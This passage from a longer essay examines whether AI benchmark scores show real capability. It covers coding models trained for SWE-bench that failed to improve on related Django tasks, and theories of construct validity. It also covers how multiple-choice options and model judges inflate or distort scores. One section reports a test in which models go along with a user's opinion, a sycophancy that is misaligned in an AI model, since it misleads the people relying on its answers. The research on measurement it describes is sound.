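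Shibaev and colleagues deliberately made the new tasks similar to the benchmark's own. They used Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark. They wrote 359 test items for each of three tasks. In generation, the model writes the body of a method (a small unit of code) from its description. In completion, it receives the first half of a method and writes the rest. In repair, it receives a file with one corrupted method and an error report, and must find and correct the method. Django's own tests then check the code. The researchers also added 341 self-contained programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

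The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points, compared with the same model before the extra training.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
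| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. Across the four other tasks, the seven models improved in 10 of 28 comparisons and got worse in 18, and no model improved on all four. The repair results are the most surprising, because six of the seven models got worse at fixing broken Django code, which sounds very similar to what they had trained for. But six of the seven got slightly better at generation, so it would be too strong to say that nothing transferred.

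Twelve of these 28 changes are smaller than the sampling error, which is about 2.6 points for a score around 60% on 359 items. Shibaev and colleagues ran each test only once and warn against reading much into small differences. Some of the largest losses are hard to interpret, because SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The models had also learned to work as agents, using tools over several steps, while the new tests gave them a single attempt without tools. This mismatch could lower a model's score even if the model knew as much about code as before.

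A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Shibaev and colleagues trained a large model and a small one separately on each of the three Django tasks, producing six new models. All six improved on the task they were trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. In 18 comparisons on the other tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores rose in 5 and fell in 13. The large model trained on completion gained 14.5 points on that task but lost 22.8 on repair. These were ordinary training runs, and gains might transfer better with more careful training. But developers who tested only the trained task would have thought that all six models had become better programmers.

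This is good evidence against inferring general improvement from a gain that followed training for the benchmark, but much weaker evidence about models that improve on many benchmarks at once. Shibaev and colleagues accept that a large, consistent gap between a small model and a leading one is often reasonable shorthand for a difference in capability, and think benchmarks are least reliable for choosing between models with similar scores. But even a clear lead can reverse. Before any extra training, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 23.0% to 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified but lost 43.5% to 60.2% on completion.

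### Hardt on rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of what the critics say. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists their complaints, including that fixed test sets narrow research, that competition invites gaming, and that many results don't transfer to the real world. In an article with the same title, he writes of the critics' case, "All of this is true." Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He thinks the critics haven't explained why a field that progressed by competing on benchmarks progressed at all.

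His explanation is that rankings of models transfer much better than their scores. A model's accuracy on one set of images poorly predicts its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the better model on the first is usually the better model on the second. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to be as different from ImageNet as they could make it while keeping the same size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

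This result is strong evidence that success on ImageNet shows something beyond ImageNet. But the networks were trained on the new task before they were tested on it, so the experiment shows that some designs learn from images better than others. It doesn't show that a particular trained network can handle unfamiliar images.

Hardt doesn't expect language model rankings to be as stable. Models now train on much of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Leaderboards often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. When models grade the answers, they tend to favour their own.

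He recommends correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this approach. When researchers tested models directly, the models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The rankings were much more consistent after the models had been trained on each task. Such rankings suit a researcher who wants to know which model has more potential, but they are less useful to a customer who plans to use a model without further training.

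Other recent evidence on language model rankings is mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with those from HELM. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four where differences in prompting affected how models formatted their answers. Only three models appeared in both datasets, though, so a single swap of neighbours would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that rankings on most tasks stayed fairly stable when researchers used fewer items from the same test set. When they used items retrieved from elsewhere as evidence about the same use, the new ranking often had little relation to the original, and sometimes a negative one.

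Rankings are more trustworthy than scores when the same models face similar tasks with similar preparation, but they don't measure how good each model is. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real scientific requests, three AI judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955, where 1 is perfect. Two of the judges scored two of the nine models at 8 or higher on the marking scheme, while the third scored none that high. A scientist could therefore rely on the judges' order to choose the best of the nine, but whether any model reached 8 depends on the judge.

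## The view that a score's meaning depends on the evidence for its interpretation

The optimist and the sceptic both need a belief about which differences between tasks matter, and neither can get it from the test items. On a third view, whoever interprets a score has to state that belief and support it with evidence from outside the test. A thousand correct answers to word problems, for example, are not evidence of mathematical reasoning until somebody gives a reason to connect the two.

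Psychologists have held this view for decades, but they still disagree about what the evidence must establish. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl look for a network of confirmed predictions. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane look for an argument that leads from the score to its interpretation and use. Denny Borsboom requires that the capability exist and cause the differences in scores. If a model gets 90% on a set of grade-school word problems and its developer claims that it reasons mathematically, the developer would have to do different work to meet each standard.

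### Cronbach and Meehl's networks

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) start from the idea that science makes clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They call an interlocking system of such laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect theoretical properties to each other, and at least some must connect these properties to what people can observe. The laws can be statistical rather than deterministic.

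Their example is a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation.) Reporting this correlation doesn't require interpreting X. But if a psychologist says X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and the two interpretations lead to different predictions. If X measures anxiety, it should also correlate with how tense other students think someone is and with an established anxiety scale, and in the example it does, at 0.45 and 0.68. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

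To support the claim about mathematics in this way, the developer would need scores from many models. Models that do well on GSM8K should also do well on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K scores should correlate less strongly with scores on tests of common sense. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, uses this example. Cronbach and Meehl would also look at the mistakes, since a low score on a mathematics test means something different if the students kept misreading the questions.

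They would also ask what coaching for a test improves. If it improves pupils' work in school as well, the test can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only their test-taking, the test is a poor measure. The coding models that Shibaev and colleagues studied look more like the second case, since most of their gains didn't carry over to other coding tasks.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in scores comes from the property of interest, rather than a simple verdict of "valid". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a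 laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 0.60² = 36%. The share is therefore between 36% and 84%, and more studies would narrow the range.

Evidence of this kind concerns groups of models, so it can mislead about a single one. A strong correlation across fifty models does not validate the score of the developer's own model if that model has memorised the answers. Correlations can also have causes other than the capability being tested. If the same models had trained on leaked items from both GSM8K and MATH, their scores on the two benchmarks would rise together whether or not they could reason.

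### Messick and Kane's arguments

Messick thought that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and not to the test itself, so one interpretation of a benchmark can have good support while another has none. Kane turned this into a procedure, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes in four steps. The interpreter states the exact inference she wants to make, lists the conditions under which it would be valid, collects evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. She may have to repeat these steps several times. Kane compares the parts of the argument to the spans of a bridge. One faulty part can be enough to invalidate the conclusion, so it makes sense to check the weakest first.

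The evidence the developer must provide now depends on how someone wants to use the score. A school considering the model as a homework helper might infer from a score of 90% on these problems that the model will get about 90% on new problems of the same sort, that it will also cope with the problems pupils bring home, that it therefore reasons mathematically, and that the school should buy it. The first step fails if the problems had leaked, and the second may fail if the homework is full of diagrams. The last may fail even if the model reasons very well, because pupils might stop doing the exercises themselves. Messick counted social consequences like this as evidence about validity, which is the most controversial part of his theory.

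The school could also skip the third step. If it tries the model on a good sample of its own homework, it can decide whether the answers are reliable enough without having an opinion about mathematical reasoning. A buyer like this has no use for Cronbach and Meehl's network, but the developer still has to defend its broader claim.

### Borsboom's causal condition

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, offer a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. A thermometer meets the definition because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall.

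Suppose a second model gets only 60% on the word problems. In Borsboom's sense, the problems measure mathematical reasoning only if models have such an attribute and the first model scored 30 points higher because it has more of it. The AIMS Lab's chapter describes an imaginary coding benchmark that fails this condition. Its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are exactly the ones that trained on that site. Repeated runs give almost the same ranking, and all the checks of internal consistency look fine, but the scores differ because some models memorised more than others.

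The obvious way to find out what causes a score is to intervene, and the AIMS Lab suggests intervening on training, for example on the data or the objective. If developers could improve a model's reasoning without changing anything else, its score on a valid reasoning test should rise. Such clean interventions are rare, but it is easier to test for a rival cause, such as recall. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same material, but leave the word problems out of one copy's training. If only the copy that saw them scores 90%, recall explains the high score.

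Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, argue that other theories of validity confuse three separate questions: whether a test measures what its makers intend, whether there is good evidence that it does, and whether it is right to use it. They want to reserve the word "validity" for the first. An accurate test can still be used unjustly, and good intentions don't make a test more accurate. They admit that their definition is awkward for educational testing, because most educational tests measure a mixture of several kinds of knowledge, which makes it hard to name one thing that causes the scores. GSM8K has the same problem because it mixes reading with logic.

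They seem right about use. The risk that pupils will become lazy may be an excellent reason not to buy the homework helper, but it is no reason to doubt that the model can do fractions. One can also accept Borsboom's definition, which separates truth from evidence, and still work as Messick and Kane recommend. The AIMS Lab does this by treating all the evidence as evidence for the causal claim. It also explains that scores alone can't settle whether that claim is true, because two related abilities, or a single general ability behind both, can produce exactly the same pattern of scores. A benchmark could therefore pass every check and still measure something else. Cronbach and Meehl accept a similar risk when they say that a construct is "at best adopted" and never shown to be correct.

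### Freiesleben's case for networks

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks research on language models should begin with Cronbach and Meehl. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) points out that people who read that a model "reasons" tend to understand the word as they would for a person, so they expect the model to do well on legal cases as well as sums, and perhaps to have a good memory. A reasoning benchmark therefore has to be judged against these expectations, which a nomological network states explicitly.

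He takes his first network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. In that theory, reasoning has several component tasks, such as continuing a sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?) and judging syllogisms, and is related to other capabilities. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task and check, among other things, that independent benchmarks for the same task agree. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Across many models, it should correlate with scores for working memory but not with scores for emotional intelligence. Under this plan, the developer's word problems would be at most one of several components.

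Freiesleben rejects Borsboom's theory for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving as a reasoner would. Interpretability research might help by finding the parts of a network that produce particular behaviour, but Freiesleben replies that it has mostly explained narrow things such as addition or facts about Paris. He finds it too restrictive to conclude that nobody can measure a model's capabilities, since talk of capabilities helps people predict what models will do. And if a capability is just the behaviour itself, it can't play the causal role the theory requires, because success on one kind of task doesn't cause success on another.

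A better reply is that we can ask causal questions without having a theory of the mind or first finding reasoning inside the model. The experiment with two copies would show whether exposure to the word problems caused the high score, which could easily go undetected if we looked only at correlations. So even if Borsboom's full definition requires more than anyone can currently establish about reasoning, its second half identifies the mistake that worries most critics of benchmarks.

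Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's theory spreads validity over so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it becomes hard to say where it is established. He also thinks the theory offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical properties typically need a network. This is true, but Kane can accept it without giving up his theory. His procedure begins by specifying the inference, and the argument must include a network if that inference is about reasoning in general, but not if it is about the school's homework. Freiesleben allows that the theories may be complementary, and expects Messick and Kane's to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

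Freiesleben's own proposal faces two difficulties. First, Borsboom doubted that a network can fix the meaning of psychological terms, since few if any have been embedded in laws precise enough for that. Freiesleben has a good answer, which is that psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of capabilities, but researchers can easily give the same model another benchmark. Second, the network comes from a theory about people. Some studies suggest that language models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory, which we wouldn't expect from the theory. Either the benchmarks are bad or reasoning has a different place in models than in people, and we can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is a sensible starting point, but someone who always blamed the benchmarks could protect any network from any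 result. Cronbach and Meehl were stricter, and thought that a claim about a test can't be maintained after recurrent negative results.

### Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions

With Sebastian Zezulka, Freiesleben has also applied Kane's procedure to benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of an inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The measurement and the assumptions together imply the conclusion, but the measurement alone usually doesn't. They divide the common conclusions into five types.

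| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do equally well on new items of the same kind | The items are independent of the model, come from one distribution by random sampling, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do equally well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and a score by one metric is informative about others |
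| Conceptualisation | It would do equally well on the task in general | The problems capture the essentials of the task, the data represent it adequately, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better on the task | The models are diverse enough, the dataset is large enough, and it includes the relevant information |
| Decision | Somebody should act on the score in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

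These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. For a capability such as mathematical reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka supplement the first three types with a plausible theory of the capability and its relations to others, and with items that represent the behaviour the theory connects with it, so the developer would still need a network.

They apply the scheme to ImageNet, asking whether a model's error rate there is also its error rate at classifying images in general. Other researchers had rebuilt the test set by the original method, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. The scoring is also a problem because each image has one official label, although about 20% have several plausible ones. A model succeeds if the official label is among its five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer,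 tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" succeed. A list with the standard schnauzer, the giant schnauzer and a street sign fails, even if the dog is sitting in a street. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the error rates don't carry over to image classification in general, but that the rankings carry over well enough to track progress. They reach much the same conclusion as Hardt by asking which condition fails.

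Their other case is a 2017 competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores support the conclusion that predictions from the data typically available will be poor, but not the stronger conclusion that lives are inherently unpredictable. The survey recorded 12,942 features for each family, far more than there were families to learn from, and follow-up interviews revealed influences it had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

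### Bean and colleagues' review

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues is the best available source on how much of this evidence benchmark makers provide. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly covering 2018 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed articles that clearly didn't qualify, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

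Most of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the choice of items was often less principled. Of the benchmarks, 55.2% used some targeted sampling, in which the makers define a range of tasks and choose strategically within it, and 17.1% used some random sampling. Another 27.0% relied partly on data that was easily available, and 12.3% relied on it entirely. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

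Slightly more than half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. That figure is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Of all the articles, 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 32.4% compared them with human performance. The reviewers recorded only 18 cases in which an article's claims went beyond the scope of its own definition, against 435 in which they did not. The more common problem is apparently that benchmark makers define something broad and then give too little evidence that the items measure it.

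These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer coded each article, and agreement on the 46 articles that reviewers coded twice was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and those may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each.

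1. **Define the phenomenon.** Say what the definition leaves out, and measure separable parts separately. It can help to state what doesn't count, for example that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning.
2. **Measure only that phenomenon.** If the items require a strict output format, test the format separately or allow retries.
3. **Choose representative items.** A small, well-designed set can be better than a large one.
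4. **Be open about reused data.** Explain what changed and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. **Prepare for leaks.** Test for them and hold some items back.
6. **Use statistics.** Report the number of items, justify it, and give the uncertainty of every main score.
7. **Analyse the errors.** Check whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the target. GSM8K's makers didn't do this.
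8. **Justify the validity of the benchmark.** Give the reasons for each choice, from the definition to the scoring.

Messick and Kane would ask for most of what is on this list. Comparing a benchmark with others for similar phenomena is a small step towards a nomological network, and checking whether test items leaked into the training data can rule out one rival explanation for a high score. Nothing on the list requires proof that the capability exists.

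### Whether the standards are too demanding

An AI researcher could fairly object that validation takes too long. Models may master a benchmark within a year of its release, so a team that spends two years validating one will have a well-understood test that no longer separates any models. Psychologists haven't managed it either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 recommendation to quantify validity with networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Hardt would add that machine learning made a great deal of progress without this kind of validation.

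But how much evidence someone needs depends on what she wants to claim. The developer needs very little to publish the 90% today as a score on grade-school word problems. She needs more if she calls it a measure of mathematical reasoning, but she doesn't have to call it that. No one requires a complete case from the start, either. Cronbach and Meehl expected a new construct to have few connections. They used the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch and later trusted more than touch. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they ask makers to explain any items they skip.

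Several of the neglected checks are quick. Calculating the standard error takes a minute (it is about 1.3 points for a score of 90% on 500 independently sampled items), and reading a hundred wrong answers takes an afternoon. Repeated runs of an expensive model cost more, and Bean and colleagues accept that they may sometimes be unaffordable. The work keeps some value after models master the items, because the next benchmark for the same capability can reuse the definition and much of the argument.

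The complaint is much stronger against Borsboom's condition. To find out what causes a model's score, researchers may have to retrain it with different data. This is expensive for a large model, and for most commercial models only the developers could do it, because outsiders have no access to the training data. Outsiders have to rely on weaker interventions, such as changing the items and seeing whether the score changes.

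## Whether high scores survive a change of answer format

Removing the answer options is a simple way to test whether a model can solve arithmetic problems in general or only when given four options. In most tests, scores drop, sometimes by more than 30 points, but the models still get many of the questions right.

### How options help

In the problem about Maya's pencils, she buys seven boxes of 12 and gives away 15, and the answer options are 4, 69, 84 and 99. A model that can't do the calculation could still choose 69 in several ways.

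A model can guess, with a one in four chance of success. It can use a rough estimate to rule out 4, which is far too few, and 99, which is more than seven boxes of 12 hold, and then guess between 69 and 84. It can work back from an option, by adding 15 to 69 and checking that 84 pencils fill seven boxes. Or it can make an arithmetic mistake and still choose the right option. If it multiplies 12 by 7 and gets 86, it ends up with 71, which isn't listed, so it picks 69 as the nearest option.

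The earlier formula for blind guessing is easy to extend to elimination. If a model knows a share k of the answers and otherwise guesses among the m options it can't rule out, its expected score is S = k + (1 − k)/m, so

k = (S − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions and guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If it can't rule out any options, it knows (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 73%, of the answers. If it can always rule out one wrong option, it knows 70%, and if it can always rule out two, it knows (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 60%. We can't tell from the score alone which case is true. The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model never eliminates an option, so it overestimates how much a model knows if it does. Working backward from the options, or picking the one nearest to the model's own answer, can inflate a score even more, because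 these strategies can guarantee a correct choice when the model didn't know the answer.

### Options without questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes early evidence from Balepur and colleagues, who in 2024 gave language models the answer options without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer.

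In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On items it hadn't trained on, it got 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Random guessing would get 25% and 10%. MMLU-Pro's developers added options partly to make the test harder, but they used a language model to write the extra wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues suspect that such answers are easier to tell apart from the right one. The model also got 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

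These results show that the options contain clues, but they don't show that a model uses those clues when it can also read the question. Before the special training, the same Qwen3-4B model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. To find out how much the options contribute to an ordinary score, researchers have to give models the same questions with and without the options.

### Choosing an answer and computing it

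Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems in two formats. In one, the model chose from four lettered options. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a short program to calculate the answer. The researchers counted a calculated answer as correct if it was within 5% of the stored answer, and also scored the same answers with a 20% margin. They ran three models in both formats themselves. For the other three (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B), they took the multiple-choice scores from the earlier benchmark that had supplied the problems.

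| Model | Chose an option | Chose, corrected for blind guessing | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
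| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

The last column compares the corrected choice score with the more generous computed score, so neither blind guessing nor near misses can explain the gap. Faulty answer keys explain some of it. The 670 problems came from 67 templates, and an audit found defective keys in 19 of those templates. Dropping them shrank the gap to between 12 and 27 points. Computed scores rose by 6 to 18 points and choice scores by only 2 to 6, because models had often chosen the stored answer even when it was faulty.

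Elimination can't explain everything that remains. If Gemini-3.1-Pro had been able to rule out two options on every problem, its 94.5% would still imply that it knew 89% of the answers, far more than it computed. The responses suggest two other explanations. On problems where a model's program was badly wrong, the model often reached the same wrong value when it had options, then chose the closest one. In some responses, the model noted that its calculated value wasn't on the list. Other problems asked for several quantities, and a single letter earned full credit even though the model's program got at least one of them wrong.

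The second condition also tests programming, but this added little difficulty for the stronger models. On a separate set of 436 problems, the scores of models that can program differed by no more than about 3 points between answers in code and answers in prose. For the weakest models, Ran and colleagues advise treating the gap as an upper limit on the effect of the format. I expect a smaller gap in subjects such as history, where there is usually no option "nearest" to a wrong answer.

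### Pooling the options of several questions

Benchmark makers write wrong options to be plausible for one particular question, and a model can often rule some of them out. To measure this elimination across many subjects while keeping multiple choice, Eltahir and colleagues take several questions about the same passage, image or topic, merge their options into one list, and ask the model to give each question a different option. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20, so the chance of guessing all five correctly falls from (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand, to 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), about one in two million.

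A model that recognises the right answer should also find it in the longer list. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the points a model loses its "elimination credit", because they attribute those points to ruling out options in ordinary multiple choice. They tested eighteen models on eight benchmarks, and pooling made the task harder for every model. Weaker models generally lost more. On QuALITY, which asks about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%.

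The length of the 20-option list did not by itself lower scores on QuALITY. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, all eleven text models did at least as well as they had with four options. They lost points only when the list contained plausible wrong answers.

The term "elimination credit" is still slightly too strong. A model with partial knowledge might correctly prefer an answer to three alternatives but not to nineteen, and it isn't obvious that the ordinary test gave it too much credit. But another result suggests that many models do choose the least bad option. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers from each QuALITY list and told the models they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose a listed option for at least 87% of the questions that no longer had a correct answer.

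Strong models' scores fall far less when answer options are pooled than they did in the atmospheric-science study. The two results are compatible because the pooled list still contains the right answer. Pooling makes elimination harder, but a model can still work back from an option or use the list to catch its own mistake. The models had to answer with little or no extended reasoning, so the losses might differ for models that reason first.

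### Tests on which options lower the score

Answer options don't always raise scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. The items came from MMLU and three tests of safety-related behaviour: BBQ, which tests whether models fall back on social stereotypes; TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions; and a sycophancy test, which tests whether they go along with a user's opinion. A higher score is better on all four.

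| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Effect of options (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | +9.2 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | −4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | −5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | −19.6 |

All five models scored higher on MMLU with answer options and higher on BBQ without them. GPT-5.2, for instance, rose from 90.0% to 99.2% on BBQ when the options were removed. Gringras suggests as a possible explanation that the options show the model a tempting answer, such as a sycophantic reply, that it would have to come up with itself in an open-ended test.

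The samples are small, and the two versions were marked differently. A program extracted the chosen letter, but another language model judged the open answers, so the differences may come partly from the judge. Some MMLU questions also made little sense without their options. When Gringras left out three items whose wording referred to the choices, the advantage of multiple choice in direct tests fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. Even so, the opposite signs make it hard to correct for format by subtracting a fixed number of points from every multiple-choice score.

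### Whether the order of models changes

Hardt defended benchmarks by arguing that rankings survive changes that scores don't. Changes of format partly support this. In the atmospheric-science study, only two of the six models swapped places. DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points at choosing answers but lost to it by 6 at computing them. With pooled options, the rank correlation with ordinary multiple choice was 0.87 to 0.97 on four text benchmarks, but only 0.65 to 0.82 on three image and video benchmarks.

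Rankings were less stable in other comparisons. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 came first with answer options, but Claude Opus 4.6 came first without them, by 15 points. Chandak and colleagues, including Hardt, tested 17 models on questions that people could answer without seeing the options. Several models' ranks changed substantially when the options were removed. On MMLU-Pro, for example, R1 Distill Llama 70B fell considerably, while some of OpenAI's smaller chat models rose.

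Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, compared models' multiple-choice and open-ended rankings on questions about images. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third, where the two rankings were almost unrelated. The comparison covered only a few fairly small models, and the researchers didn't systematically check the model that judged the open-ended answers.

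Rankings can change because choosing an option is partly a separate skill, which developers can train. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B solved 47.7% of the test questions when given options and 26.6% when the questions were open. After extra training on multiple choice alone, its score with options rose to 53.2%, but its open score stayed at 26.6%. Training on all four formats raised the open score to 34.2%. A developer who trained only on multiple choice could therefore overtake a rival on a leaderboard without making the model better at producing answers.

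### The judge's own errors

Defenders of multiple choice can reasonably reply that open formats introduce errors too. Free-text answers have to be graded, usually by another language model, and the grader's mistakes are an effect of the open format, just as lucky guesses are an effect of multiple choice.

In *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of legal questions, the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%, when checked against human graders.

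*Beyond Case Law* (2026) attributes this to strictness about answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, found instead that its judge was slightly too lenient. Judges also sometimes accept answers that are correct only by accident. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a model responded five times that it had found nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to include the stored answer. The automated grader accepted all five.

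A judge as strict as the one for the legal questions could by itself produce a gap like the 9.2 points on MMLU. In the atmospheric-science study by Ran and colleagues, a program graded the answers by comparing numbers, so a strict judge can't explain the gap. That study is therefore better evidence that answer options inflate scores, although it covers only one kind of problem.

### Answer matching

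Chandak and colleagues propose a remedy called answer matching. The model under test receives the question without answer choices and responds in its own words. A second model then checks whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer. Because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem, even a small one can do this well.

"Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation" first compared grading methods on MATH, where a program can check the answers. It measured how well each method agreed with the program after correcting for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that compared responses with the stored answer scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, scored 0.98 at the same task but only 0.72 when it had to judge responses without the stored answer. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly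 because it gave credit for problems that the model couldn't solve without seeing the options.

The average score can hide this kind of disagreement, because two methods can give almost the same score while giving credit for different problems. In another version of the test, the model saw one option at a time and had to say whether it was correct. It scored about 50%, close to the 52% it got with answer matching, but the agreement with the program was only 0.43.

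On MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, no program can check the answers, so two people graded the responses. The best matchers agreed with the two graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) found the same with another model grading 400 short answers. That model's agreement with the two annotators was 0.97 and 0.93, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.95.

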